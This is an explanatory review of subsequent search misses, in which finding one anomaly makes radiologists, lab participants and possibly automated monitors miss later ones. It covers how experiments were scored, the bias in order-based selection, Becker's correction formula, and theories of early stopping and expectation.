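# Whether finding one anomaly makes people and automated monitors miss later ones

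## What it means for one find to hide another

When people search an image for several things at once, they are often more likely to miss one after they have found another. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and called it satisfaction of search. Psychologists took it up around 2010 and mostly call it a subsequent search miss.

A radiologist reading a chest film might report an obvious nodule, a round white spot in one lung, but miss a thin, faint crack in a rib on the other side. The same radiologist would have been more likely to catch the crack if the nodule had not been there, even though the crack would have looked exactly the same. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of the field by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), attributes up to a third of the mistakes in certain kinds of radiological reading to such errors.

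Programs now do a good deal of searching too, scanning sensor readings, computer code and documents for anomalies. Whether one find makes them miss others depends on what goes wrong in the radiologist's case, because several different failures look the same to an observer.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A target is any item the searcher is meant to report, such as a lesion, a weapon in a suitcase, a bug, or a rule violation. The hit rate, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real targets that the searcher reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free cases in which the searcher reports a target.

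Suppose a radiologist reads 200 films, 100 of which contain a faint lesion. She reports a lesion on 80 of those 100, a hit rate of 80%, and on 30 of the 100 films without one, a false-alarm rate of 30%. If we add an obvious nodule to all 200 films and ignore what she writes about it, her hit rate for the faint lesions drops to 70%.

The explanation depends on her false alarm rate. If it stays at 30%, her sensitivity has fallen, meaning she has become worse at telling lesions from normal tissue. If it drops to 20%, her sensitivity is unchanged on the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, but her criterion has changed. She demands more evidence before she reports anything, so she has fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

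A reader may miss a second lesion because she has adopted a stricter criterion for reporting one or because she has become less sensitive to lesions. The miss matters equally to the patient in both cases, but the remedies differ. Relaxing a strict criterion leads to more false alarms and does not restore lost sensitivity. Researchers cannot distinguish the two causes from hit rates alone, yet psychologists working on the effect have mostly recorded only hit rates. Adamo and colleagues suggest that they start counting false alarms, as the radiologists do.

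### How the effect got two names

Tuddenham (1962) and Smith (1967), both writing on errors in radiology, proposed that a reader who finds an abnormality becomes satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops looking. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, credit Tuddenham with the phrase, while *Great expectations* (2021), a study of how instructions affect searchers, credits Smith.

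*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) reported the first controlled test of the effect, conducted at the University of Iowa. The researchers took chest images that already contained lesions and added a simulated nodule elsewhere, so that the original lesion was identical with and without the nodule. They scored only readers' responses to the original lesions. Readers' average accuracy fell when the nodule was present (p = 0.025 on one standard index). Pooling all the readers' responses gave p = 0.08 on the same index, so this first evidence for the effect was only moderately strong.

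A year later the same group timed radiologists and found that they spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one. Radiologists who were satisfied with their first find and stopped searching should have been quicker. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) therefore treats the early-stopping explanation as refuted and the name "satisfaction of search" as left over from it.

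Meanwhile, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "Satisfaction of Search"*, found the effect in students with no medical training doing non-medical searches, so it cannot be peculiar to X-rays or the people who read them. They suggested that a baggage screener who spots a water bottle might overlook a box cutter as a result. In 2013 Adamo, Cain and Mitroff proposed the name "subsequent search misses", which describes the error without explaining it. Wolfe and colleagues call the new term theory-neutral. *Great expectations* gives a slightly different reason for using it, which is that several mechanisms are at work and the old name fits only one of them.

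The old name, "satisfaction of search", is still used, sometimes for the effect and sometimes for the theory that searchers stop too soon. The theory has regained support from Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), who report in *Satisfaction of search* that early stopping is a substantial cause of the effect in a task they built to resemble reading medical images.

### Three things "masking" can mean

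Saying that one target masks another leaves a lot open, as one case shows. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass on that side, which turned out to be cancer. A later CT scan showed a second mass, in her left breast. When doctors went back to the mammogram, they found a slight asymmetry there that had been missed at the first reading, and this was cancer too.

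The article presents the case as an example of satisfaction of search, and it may well be one. But nobody knows whether the reader would have caught the left-sided asymmetry on an otherwise clean mammogram. If the reader would have missed it anyway, the mass on the right did not cause the miss. A single case cannot show the effect, because the effect is a change in the odds of a miss.

Suppose, though, that the right-sided mass did contribute. It could have done so in three ways, which we can tell apart by making small changes to the story.

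- *The mass was there.* Imagine that the reader had overlooked both tumors. No find came first, so no find can be to blame, yet the mass might still have done harm by drawing the eye or cluttering the picture. This is a presence effect: a loss of detection that another target causes by being in the image, whether or not anyone finds it.
- *The reader found the mass.* Imagine instead that the right breast was healthy, and that the reader mistook a patch of normal tissue for a tumor and then missed the real one on the left. Now there was no other target to be present, and only the act of finding something is left as a cause. Hollingworth and colleagues single out this sequence, a false alarm followed by a missed malignancy, as especially dangerous. When the first find is a real target, the resulting error is a subsequent search miss in the strict sense.
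- *The reader saw the asymmetry and left it out.* Imagine a recording in which the reader murmurs "slight asymmetry on the left, probably nothing" and then dictates a report on the right breast only. Neither the search nor the eyesight failed. The reader noticed the later target and did not report it.

Most of the classic evidence from radiology does not separate the first two. Berbaum's design compares films with and without an added nodule, without accounting for which abnormality the reader reported first. Adamo and colleagues point out that some of the published figures could therefore include a "mere presence effect", and they leave isolating it to future work.

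The 2026 experiment shows how hard that is. Hollingworth and colleagues asked 60 people to hunt for semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests. A picture could contain an easy face, a hard one, both or neither. People found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when an easy face shared the picture, with the hard face in the same place both times. In the pictures with two faces, the outcomes were these:

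| What people found | Share of two-face trials |
|---|---|
| Easy face, then hard face | 41.1% |
| Easy face only | 48.3% |
| Hard face, then easy face | 5.6% |
| Hard face only | 1.4% |
| Neither | 3.6% |

The ten-point drop is solid, but it comes from comparing pictures that had an easy face with pictures that did not. On its own, it is evidence about the effect of the easy face being present, not of finding it. Looking only at trials where people found the easy face first would not reliably isolate the effect of finding it, because selecting trials this way can produce an effect where none exists, as Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) show in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. This experiment also has few trials in which people missed the easy face to compare them with, since people found it in about 95% of the pictures that contained it. Other evidence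 suggests that finding is the cause, chiefly that the people who gave up soonest after a first find showed the largest effect.

The best evidence on reporting comes from *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), published twenty-five years after Berbaum's group first tested the effect. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. At the middle of their range of confidence, hits fell from about 35% to 29%, and false reports of other abnormalities fell from about 12% to 8%. This is the pattern from the worked example with the strict criterion, now seen in real readers. When the team reanalyzed their older film studies with the same methods, they found the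 same reluctance, but also a real loss of accuracy. They say they do not know why the effect changed.

A stricter criterion does not prove that readers consciously saw the lesion and decided not to report it. An earlier experiment by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000), *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, tested for this. Twenty observers said aloud which features they were considering as they read 58 chest films, and stated separately what they would report. A lesion that someone saw and then rejected should appear in the commentary but not in the report. Observers had failed to recognize most of the lesions they missed. However, talking seems to have made them more careful, and it shrank the effect so much that this conclusion rests on the few errors that remained.

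The distinction between not noticing and not reporting may also not be clear. *I'll ask you again* (Ernst and Wolfe, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that people who deny having seen an unexpected object can still answer forced-choice questions about it better than chance.

### Three similar errors

Searchers miss things for many reasons that need no first find, and three of them are easy to confuse with the effect.

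The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets because they are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which the detection rate fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of cases containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view that one was not looking for, because attention was elsewhere. Wolfe and colleagues describe a study in which 20 of 24 radiologists looking for nodules in a lung scan failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had put into it.

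A missed incidental finding is a failure to report something that matters but was not the reason for the search. For example, a radiologist checks a film for pneumonia, correctly finds none, and overlooks clear signs of lung cancer.

The boundaries between these categories are not quite settled. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) describes a reader who missed a collapsed lung on a spine film of a boy with scoliosis, and classifies the error as inattentional blindness. Under Wolfe and colleagues' definitions, it looks more like a missed incidental finding, because a collapsed lung, unlike a gorilla, is something radiologists know they should report.

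Of the three, rarity causes the most trouble for studies of subsequent search misses, because a later target can easily be of a rarer kind than the first, and people may miss it for that reason alone. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) found that people watching a continuous display missed relatively rare targets more often, even when common targets were plentiful.

In *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022) tried to separate the effect of a target's prevalence from the effect of having already found another target. Participants missed unusual or loosely defined targets more often, regardless of which target they found first. The researchers concluded that prevalence explained the misses and that no subsequent search misses had occurred. I would not rely heavily on this conclusion, because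 the first of the two experiments had 14 usable participants, and in one part of it people did worse with two targets than with one.

### The same effect in a machine

A program can show "the same effect" as people in the sense that its results follow the same pattern. On matched material, it reports a later target less often after finding another one than when that target is alone, and a change in its false alarms does not explain the difference. In a stronger sense, "the same effect" means that the pattern also has the same cause as in people.

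A program can easily fail to report a second anomaly even when finding the first did not make it worse at detecting the second. A simple outlier test, for example, flags any value that lies far from the average relative to the spread of the data. One enormous value pulls the average toward itself and inflates the spread, so a moderate outlier that would have stood out before no longer does. Statisticians call this masking. It is a presence effect, because the enormous value changes the average and the spread before the test has flagged anything. An alarm system that mutes all further alerts for ten minutes after the first is a different case, since it may detect the second event and then discard it.

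A language model that reviews a document is closer to the human case because it writes its findings one after another, and each finding becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. A first find could therefore affect later ones, but only experiments can show whether it does and whether it makes later finds more or less likely.

The stronger sense is hard to establish for any machine because researchers still dispute the cause in people. Adamo and colleagues list three established theories: searchers stop too soon, they keep looking for more of what they just found, or the first find uses up attention and memory. Each has some support, but none explains all the results. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. A radiologist who stopped early can look again, but the outlier test has already used every number it was given.

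## How to measure the effect without creating it

A single miss cannot show the effect, so researchers use many searches to compare how often people report a target when it is alone with how often they report it after finding something else. For several years psychologists made this comparison in a way that exaggerated the effect, and in at least two experiments the method produced an effect where there was none.

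### The same film with and without a nodule

Berbaum's 1990 test compared the same chest films with and without an added nodule, and later radiological studies followed this design. Because only the added nodule differs between the two versions, the original lesion is equally faint and its surroundings equally cluttered in both. Berbaum's group used nodules because few other abnormalities could be simulated realistically, according to a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues.

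Readers also rate their confidence, so researchers can tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Suppose a reader rates every film from 1 (surely normal) to 4 (surely abnormal). If the researchers count only her 4s as reports, she might have a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Counting the 3s as well might give 65% and 15%, and adding the 2s might give 85% and 40%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

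A reader who only becomes more cautious moves down the same curve of hits against false alarms, with fewer of both, while one who gets worse at telling lesions from normal tissue has a lower curve. The area under the curve measures a reader's accuracy as the chance that she rates a random film with a lesion higher than a random film without one. To draw the curves, researchers also need films with no original lesion, shown with and without the added nodule, because those films supply the false alarms.

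The design still doesn't account for the order in which a reader finds abnormalities, so it measures the effect of adding a nodule rather than the effect of finding it. The standard analysis even includes films on which the reader never noticed the nodule.

### T shapes among L shapes

Psychologists built simpler searches to isolate the effect of finding a target. Adamo, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a typical one in *How to correctly put the “subsequent” in subsequent search miss errors*. Each display held 25 small figures made of two bars. One or two were targets, whose bars formed a T. The rest were distractors, whose crossbar sat slightly off-center to make a lopsided L. Participants had up to 15 seconds to click on each T they found, and they pressed the space bar when they thought they had them all. For half the participants, every display with two Ts had a dark one that was easy to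 spot and a pale one that was not.

The clicks record which T a person found first. But unlike the radiologists' studies, the early laboratory studies collected no confidence ratings, so there was no way to draw ROC curves, and generated their one-target and two-target displays separately at random, so the displays were equally hard only on average.

The scoring also changed over time. Fleck and colleagues, who brought the effect into the laboratory in 2010, took the two-target displays in which people found the dark T at any point and measured how often they also found the pale one. Cain and Mitroff (2013) counted only displays in which people found the dark T first. This suited the theories better, since they all concern what happens after a find, but it also introduced a bias.

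### Where the bias comes from

Call the target of interest A and the other target B. Imagine a searcher who finds A in 60% of the displays where it is alone and B in 90% of the displays where it is alone. Assume that finding one has no influence at all on finding the other. In 1,000 displays with both targets, she should find both in 0.6 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 540. Assume that in 70% of those 540 she comes across B first. Her results are then:

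| What she finds | Displays |
|---|---|
| B, then A | 378 |
| A, then B | 162 |
| B only | 360 |
| A only | 60 |
| Neither | 40 |

She finds A in 378 + 162 + 60 = 600 displays, or 60%, the same rate as when A is alone. But in the 738 displays where she finds B first, she finds A in 378, or 51%. A researcher who keeps only those displays would seem to find a subsequent search miss effect of nine percentage points, even though the example assumes there is none.

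The nine points are missing because the rule discards the 162 displays where she found A and then B, all of which are successes for A, but keeps all 360 displays where she found B and missed A. Put another way, A is easier to spot in some displays than in others. When it is easy, she tends to find it before B, and the rule discards the display. The displays left for measuring A as a "second" target are therefore harder on average than those in the single-target baseline, which keeps the easy ones.

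Adamo and colleagues checked in 2019 that real searchers behave like this. For every display with two Ts, they made two copies, each with a different T replaced by an L, to see how well people found each T alone. In these single-T displays, people found the Ts they had found first in the two-T displays more often and faster than the others.

The size of the bias depends on how often people find A when it is alone and on how regularly B comes first. Applying the same arithmetic to other values gives these spurious losses, in percentage points:

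| Hit rate for A alone | B first in 90% | B first in 70% | B first in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 12.4 |

(The percentages across the top are shares of displays where the searcher finds both A and B.) If B always comes first, there is no bias, because there are no early finds of A for the rule to discard.

This bias also makes comparisons between groups risky. In 2019, Adamo and colleagues thought that when earlier studies reported a larger effect in one condition than another, the direction was probably right, because the bias should be about equal across conditions. Becker and colleagues reply that the bias is equal only if the hit rates and the order of finds are equal, which may not have been the case in some of those studies. Even without the bias, the choice of baseline matters a good deal. In *Great expectations*,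 two groups given different instructions found both targets in similar shares of two-target displays (56% and 53%), but they differed significantly on the usual measure of the effect, which compares second-target accuracy with accuracy on single targets.

Fleck's older rule avoids this flaw. The imaginary searcher finds B at some point in 900 displays and finds A in 540 of those, so the rule gives the correct answer, 60%. But her score would also fall if finding A made her miss B, so a low score does not show which target, once found, made her miss the other.

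The bias comes from selecting cases by the order of the finds, which, according to Adamo and colleagues, a 1994 radiology study of missed fractures did not do. The effect in that study became significant only after the researchers dropped the 15% of cases where readers had not reported the distracting abnormality. Becker and colleagues argue that this brings in the same bias, because readers must have caught the fracture in most of the dropped cases. But if the two finds are independent, readers catch the fracture just as often in the remaining cases, so dropping some changes nothing on average. A better reason for caution is that the effect appeared in a subset after the full analysis had failed to show it.

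### Two attempts at a fair baseline

Biggs (2017), in *Getting satisfied with “satisfaction of search”*, describes four scoring methods, none of which removes the bias. One of them, the "dependent" method, does try to predict performance on displays with two targets, but it miscalculates. If a searcher finds A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, an independent search for B should still succeed about half the time after she has found A, before any allowance for order. Biggs instead expects 40%, which is the chance of finding both targets.

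Adamo and colleagues suggest multiplying the two single-target hit rates and checking whether people find both targets less often than the product predicts. People did find both less often when all the Ts were black (55.3% against an expected 62.5%). For the dark and pale Ts, however, the paper compares the product, 54.4%, with 45.3%, the hit rate for pale Ts among displays where people found the dark one first. The product is an expected rate of finding both Ts, so it isn't comparable with a hit rate that counts only displays where one T had already been found.

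Their main proposal is better. It uses the matched sets of three displays with the same layout: one with both Ts, and one with each T alone. If someone finds the dark T first in the two-target display, the method compares her success with the pale T there to her success with the same pale T alone. The baseline excludes the single-target display of whichever T she found first in the pair, so the easy cases should disappear from both sides of the comparison.

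Matching made surprisingly little difference. Thirty students found 64.3% of all the pale Ts that appeared alone, 62.2% of the matched ones among these, and 45.3% of those that came second, after a dark T. Matching therefore reduced the effect from 19 percentage points to 17. Among the other thirty students, who saw only black Ts, it reduced the effect from 24 points to 22.

Becker and colleagues argue that it should have shrunk much more, because how hard a target is to find on a given occasion also depends on things other than the layout of the display, such as where the searcher happens to start or whether her attention lapses. They tested this with Adamo's data. If layout alone determined difficulty, people would find the pale T first in the same layouts where they found it faster than the dark T when each appeared alone. About 29% of the layouts met each condition, but only 12% met both,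 compared with about 8% expected by chance.

Later work supports them, at least for plain displays. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) had people search the same displays twice for a T among Ls. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If the display itself causes them, people should keep missing the same targets. On a plain gray background, the misses were almost entirely random. When the letters varied in contrast and appeared on a mottled background meant to resemble a mammogram, people consistently missed some targets, mostly low-contrast ones.

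*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) extended this to displays with two Ts. When one T was faint, 17.8% of displays produced a miss on both showings, compared with 4.8% when both Ts were easy to see. The extra misses came from people overlooking the same T twice, which suggests that the faint target caused them rather than the scene as a whole. Matching is therefore more useful in radiology than in a plain letter search, because a faint lesion is faint in both versions of a film. However, it cannot remove the chance variation from one search to the next.

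### Calculating what no effect would look like

Becker and colleagues gave up trying to find a fair baseline. They keep the biased score and calculate what it would be if finding B did nothing to A. The expected hit rate for A after B is:

P(A)P(B)q / [P(A)P(B)q + P(B)(1 − P(A))]

P(A) and P(B) are the hit rates for each target alone, and q is the share of both-found displays in which A was found second. The numerator is the share of displays in which the searcher finds B and then A. The denominator adds the share in which the searcher finds only B. With the example's figures of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.36), or about 0.51. Any real effect is therefore the shortfall below 51%, rather than below the 60% hit rate for A alone.

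P(B) appears in every term and cancels out. This is useful in radiology, where researchers often have no version of the film with only the added nodule and so cannot measure how often readers would find it on its own.

They first tried the method on two experiments from their own laboratory, in which a total of 59 students searched for Ts and Os among Qs and lopsided Ls. By the traditional score, both experiments showed a significant effect for both letters. With the correction, all four effects disappeared. The data favored "no effect" over "some effect" by factors of between 4.5 and 7.4, so they were not simply too weak to decide the question. A cruder check, which counted every T and O that people found in the two-target displays regardless of order, also showed no significant difference from the hit rates for single targets.

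Adamo's data on dark and pale Ts gave a different result. The 2021 review lists four analyses of that one dataset. Cohen's *d* here is the average loss divided by how much the loss varies from person to person.

| Scoring rule | When a pale T in a two-T display counts | Compared with | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and colleagues | Dark T found at any point | All pale Ts shown alone | 0.93 |
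| Cain and Mitroff | Dark T found first | All pale Ts shown alone | 1.63 |
| Adamo and colleagues | Dark T found first | Matched pale Ts shown alone | 1.50 |
| Becker and colleagues | Dark T found first | Rate expected with no effect | 0.95 |

The effect is real under every rule, but it looks nearly twice as large with the traditional score as with the corrected one. The group averages allow a rough comparison. People found 64.3% of pale Ts that appeared alone, and they found the pale T first in 28.4% of the displays where they found both. From these figures, the formula gives an expected rate of about 56%. The observed rate was 45%, so the corrected effect is about 11 percentage points, down from 19. For the all-black Ts, either of which is equally likely to come second, the expected rate is about 65% and the observed rate was 55%. The corrected effect is again about 11 points, down from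 24.

Most of the older laboratory papers report too little data for anyone to repeat this exercise, and Becker and colleagues avoid calling any particular published effect spurious. Large effects from experiments in which one target nearly always came first are probably real. Small effects from experiments with two equally visible targets deserve little confidence until someone reanalyzes them.

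### What the correction cannot settle

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent apart from any effect of the find, which is not quite true of people. Suppose the searcher from the example is alert half the time, when she finds 80% of As and every B, and drowsy the other half, when she finds 40% of As and 80% of Bs. Her averages are still 60% and 90%, but her successes now tend to fall in the same displays. Even if finding B had no effect, she would find A after B about 54% of the time rather than 51%, so a real loss of two points would go unnoticed.

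When q is estimated from the two-target displays, a real effect changes it. If finding B makes the searcher miss a third of the As she would otherwise have found next, there are fewer displays in which she finds B and then A, and q drops from 70% to 61%. The expected rate drops too, so the formula detects only about 14 of the 17 points she has lost. Becker and colleagues therefore offer a version that estimates q from single-target displays alone. They pair each of a person's search times for A with each of her search times for B, and count how often A was slower. On Adamo's data, this version gave a *d* of 0.79, compared with 0.95 for the simpler one.

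The result also depends on which displays P(A) comes from. Becker and colleagues take it from displays with A alone. The 2021 review, in restating the formula, takes it from displays with both targets, which makes it a different test. The experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues, with faces hidden in forests, shows the difference. Their lay participants found 58.3% of hard faces that appeared alone. The correction lowers the expected rate only to 55.4%, because participants seldom found the hard face first. After finding an easy face, they found 46.2% of hard faces, which is a clear effect. If P(A) is instead 48.1%, the share of hard faces they found when an easy face was also present, the expected rate is about 45% and the effect disappears. The 48.1% already includes any harm from finding the easy face, because participants nearly always found that face first.

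Single-target rates are the right choice, but a gap between the expected and observed rates can include a presence effect, because the easy face was absent from the pictures that supplied the baseline. This also applies to the 18 radiologists Hollingworth and colleagues tested, who found 47.4% of the hard faces after an easy one when the formula predicted 66.3%.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, so it cannot distinguish lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion. This is a serious gap because radiologists in more recent studies have mostly become more reluctant to report. Hollingworth and colleagues did count false alarms, and found that lay participants clicked on a spot with no face in 4.6% of one-face pictures and 3.2% of two-face pictures. A stricter criterion would lower the rate, but so would stopping sooner, since a person who searches for less time has fewer chances to click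 on anything.

Confidence ratings help, but no measure of sensitivity is perfect for searches with several targets. In *Measuring performance in multiple-target visual search*, Steelman and McCarley (2014) compared three measures while changing how willing people were to report a target, which should not affect a good measure of sensitivity. One measure changed a lot when they shifted this willingness by changing how common targets were, but barely changed when they shifted it in other ways. They recommend the measure that changed least, though it was still somewhat affected.

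### A minimum test for any monitor

Much of this trouble is avoidable if the test material is right from the start. For a human reader or a program, each test case needs four versions that are identical except for the targets:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Neither target | False alarms when there is nothing to find |
| A alone | How often the monitor reports A without B |
| B alone | How often it reports B, and false alarms when B is present |
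| A and B | How often it reports A with B present, and in which order |

Adamo's sets of three lack the empty version, so they can't show whether a monitor that has reported B also raises fewer false alarms, which would indicate a stricter criterion. A study that counts only the planted errors a language model catches in a document has the same problem.

The monitor has to give a location for each anomaly it reports, so that a false alarm elsewhere in the case is not counted as a hit, and the tester has to record the order of the reports. Confidence ratings are worth collecting if the monitor can give them. Seeing one version of a case should not affect how the monitor responds to another. Adamo and colleagues spread the three versions of a display across different parts of the session, and Hollingworth and colleagues showed each person only one version of each picture. If the monitor is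 a program, the tester can restart it for every case.

Matched sets contain twice as many single-target cases as two-target ones, so a person may come to expect one target per case and stop searching after finding it. Adamo and colleagues suggest adding unscored two-target cases to even out the numbers. The test also needs many cases because so many misses are random. Hollingworth and colleagues calculated from a pilot study that they needed 40 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and they tested 60.

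The analysis starts by comparing how often the monitor reports A with and without B present, using all the cases. If the rates are the same, there is little reason to go further. If the monitor reports A less often when B is present, Becker's formula can show whether the loss among cases where B came first is larger than selection alone would produce. Separating the effect of finding B from the effect of its presence also requires a reasonable number of cases in which the monitor misses B, so B must not be too obvious. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a monitor that misses B may just be performing poorly at the time. A program that flags everything at once, such as a simple outlier test, has no order to record, so the four versions can reveal only a presence effect.

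## Stopping too soon: satisfaction and expectation

The oldest explanation for subsequent search misses is the satisfaction theory, in which finding one target satisfies the searcher, who then stops before examining the others. According to Adamo and colleagues, nobody tested this for about thirty years. Because satisfaction is a feeling and hard to measure, researchers have mostly tested two of the theory's predictions, that people search for less time after finding a target and that they never look at the targets they miss.

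### How long people search after a find

The first test was a 1991 timing study by Berbaum's group, in which radiologists took as long over films with two abnormalities as over films with one. But total time includes the time a reader spends examining and describing what she finds, as well as the time she spends searching. If she searches for 30 seconds and spends another 10 on a nodule, she takes as long as someone who searches a film without a nodule for 40 seconds, even though the find has cut her search by a quarter. Another study by Berbaum's group provides more direct evidence by tracking readers' eyes. Readers looked at the area of the original lesion for about as long whether or not the image contained a second abnormality.

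Cain, Adamo and Mitroff (2013) recorded the eye movements of undergraduates searching simple displays and sorted their misses by where they had looked. The students rarely stopped searching immediately after finding a first target. Yet Adamo (2016), in *Grabbing Your Attention*, reports that in 55.2% of the misses they never looked at the second target. In about 20% more, they looked straight at it but did not report it. Stopping early could explain many of the misses in which they never looked at the target, but none of those in which they looked straight at it. In a 1995 study of chest films by Samuel and colleagues, only 8% of the misses involved targets that were never looked at.

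A person can search for a long time and still leave a corner unexamined, so even a target that nobody looked at does not prove that the search ended early. Better evidence comes from comparing people with one another. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff measured how long each person kept searching after finding one target, in displays where they missed the second. Those who stopped sooner showed a larger effect, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a separate test of sustained attention. General thoroughness would not easily explain this result, because thorough people should also find more targets that appear alone, and the effect is measured as a drop from that level.

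The satisfaction theory is wrong if taken literally, because people nearly always keep searching after they find one anomaly. A weaker version could still be true, in which some people keep searching but stop too soon.

### When it makes sense to stop

A radiologist has to stop searching one patient's scan to move on to the next. How long she should search depends on the chance that something is left to find and on how harmful it would be to miss it.

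Suppose a radiologist has found one lesion, and there is a 20% chance that the image contains another. If there is another, she has a 50% chance of finding it in each further ten seconds of search, and missing it would be as bad as losing five minutes of her time. The next ten seconds have a 10% chance of success, so they are worth 30 seconds to her on average. That is more than the ten seconds she would spend, so she should continue. If she finds nothing, the chance that a lesion remains drops to 11%, and another ten seconds of search are worth about 17 seconds, so she should still continue. After a second failure, the chance is 6% and ten more seconds are worth only about 9 seconds, so she should stop.

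The same arithmetic with other starting values gives these results:

| Chance of another lesion | Cost of missing it | Further search | Share of second lesions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 25% |
| 5% | 5 minutes | None | 100% |
| 20% | 1 hour | 60 seconds | 2% |
| 5% | 1 hour | 40 seconds | 6% |

The reader in the second row reasons soundly, yet she misses the second lesion whenever there is one. She has made a mistake only if she has underestimated the chance of another lesion or the harm of missing it.

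Finding one target can raise or lower the chance that another remains. In a laboratory task with at most two targets, finding one leaves at most one more. In a patient who has been in a car crash, one fracture makes another more likely, so a sensible reader of the scans would search harder after finding it. If satisfaction explains early stopping, people should cut their search short after any find, but if expectation explains it, they should do so only when the find makes further search seem less worthwhile.

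### Changing what people expect

In their ten experiments of 2010, Fleck and colleagues varied how common each kind of target was, how many targets people expected, and the pressure from rewards and time limits. People searched for Ts among Ls on a cloudy background, and each display could contain zero, one or two Ts. Clark, Cain and colleagues report in *Overcoming Hurdles in Translating Visual Search Research* that the effect grew when easy Ts were three times as common as hard ones, and when people had only 15 seconds for each display. Rarity alone does not explain the first result, because hard Ts were just as rare when they appeared alone. Both results fit the arithmetic above. A searcher who has found an easy T has little reason to expect a hard one as well, and a time limit makes each extra second of searching harder to spare.

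After people found a first target, Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked whether they expected a second. Adamo and colleagues report that people who more often expected another target kept searching for longer and missed fewer second targets. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who keeps missing second targets will see few of them and may reasonably conclude that they are rare.

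Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, avoided this problem by controlling how often second targets appeared. They hid happy and angry faces in natural scenes, much as in their later forest experiment, and varied the share of two-face images between groups. The effect was larger when two-face images were rare. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to stop searching sooner. However, rarity can also make people demand more evidence before they report anything, so the larger effect does not by itself prove that people stopped earlier.

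Hartzell (2017), in *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, measured stopping times directly. In 80 practice trials, 36 students learned that a circle or a square predicted the colors of the targets and whether there would be one or two. They then saw one of these shapes before each search for Ts among colored Ls. Once a student had found the first T, its color and the opening shape together implied a particular chance of a second. When there was no second T, the students searched for this long before giving up:

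| Chance of a second T | Average time before giving up |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.6 seconds |
| 40% | 5.7 seconds |
| 67% | 8.8 seconds |
| 77% | 9.4 seconds |

The students generally searched longer when a second T was more likely, but they searched for less time when the chance was 40% than when it was at its lowest. In the 40% case, the opening shape had signaled that the first T was unlikely to be the color it turned out to be, and Hartzell suggests that this surprise led students to give up exceptionally early.

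When a second T was present, the odds of missing it were about 3.3 times as high in the two low-chance conditions as in the others. Most of that difference came from the 40% condition, which included few trials with two Ts. The best predictor of a miss was how likely a T of that color was, rather than how likely any second T was. After the first find, students looked mostly at letters in the colors they had learned to expect next, so some of their misses may have come from looking in the wrong places rather than from stopping too soon.

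### One sentence of instructions

The researchers behind *Great expectations* changed a single sentence in the instructions. They told 39 students that each display would contain "up to 2 targets", so that it might contain none, and told another 45 that it would contain one or two. In fact every display contained at least one, and after a short practice nobody learned which targets they had missed. The results for the hard-to-see Ts were:

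| | Told 0, 1 or 2 | Told 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search time when they missed a hard T that was alone | 9.4 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Search time when they found it | 9.6 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Hard Ts found when alone | 70% | 83% |
| Hard Ts found when an easy T was also present | 65% | 65% |

Students who knew that every display contained a target kept looking until they found one. Of the 45, 31 never gave up on a lone hard T before the 15-second limit, compared with 1 of the 39 in the other group. Once they had found a T, they no longer had this reason to persist, and the two groups stopped at about the same time. The averages imply that both groups searched for another three to six seconds after clicking on the only T in the display.

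An easy T therefore seems to lower one group's accuracy by 18 percentage points and the other's by only 5. The researchers doubt that this should count as a larger subsequent search miss effect, since the whole difference comes from displays with one T. The difference does reveal a weakness in experiments where every display contains a target, including Adamo's with dark and pale Ts. People who know there is a target search unusually hard until they find one, which raises the baseline. When some displays are empty, as in the four-version test, people can't be sure there is a target.

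The instructions may also have changed how much evidence people needed before clicking. Students who thought a display might be empty clicked on a wrong letter in 3.2% of displays with one hard T, compared with 5.8% in the other group. Quitting sooner and demanding more evidence may therefore both have contributed to the gap in hits.

The gap between the groups lasted through all nine blocks of the experiment, even though both saw the same mix of displays. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who expect few targets search less and find fewer, and without feedback they don't find out they are wrong. Radiologists also rarely learn promptly what they have missed, so one who assumes that second lesions are rare could go on believing it for years.

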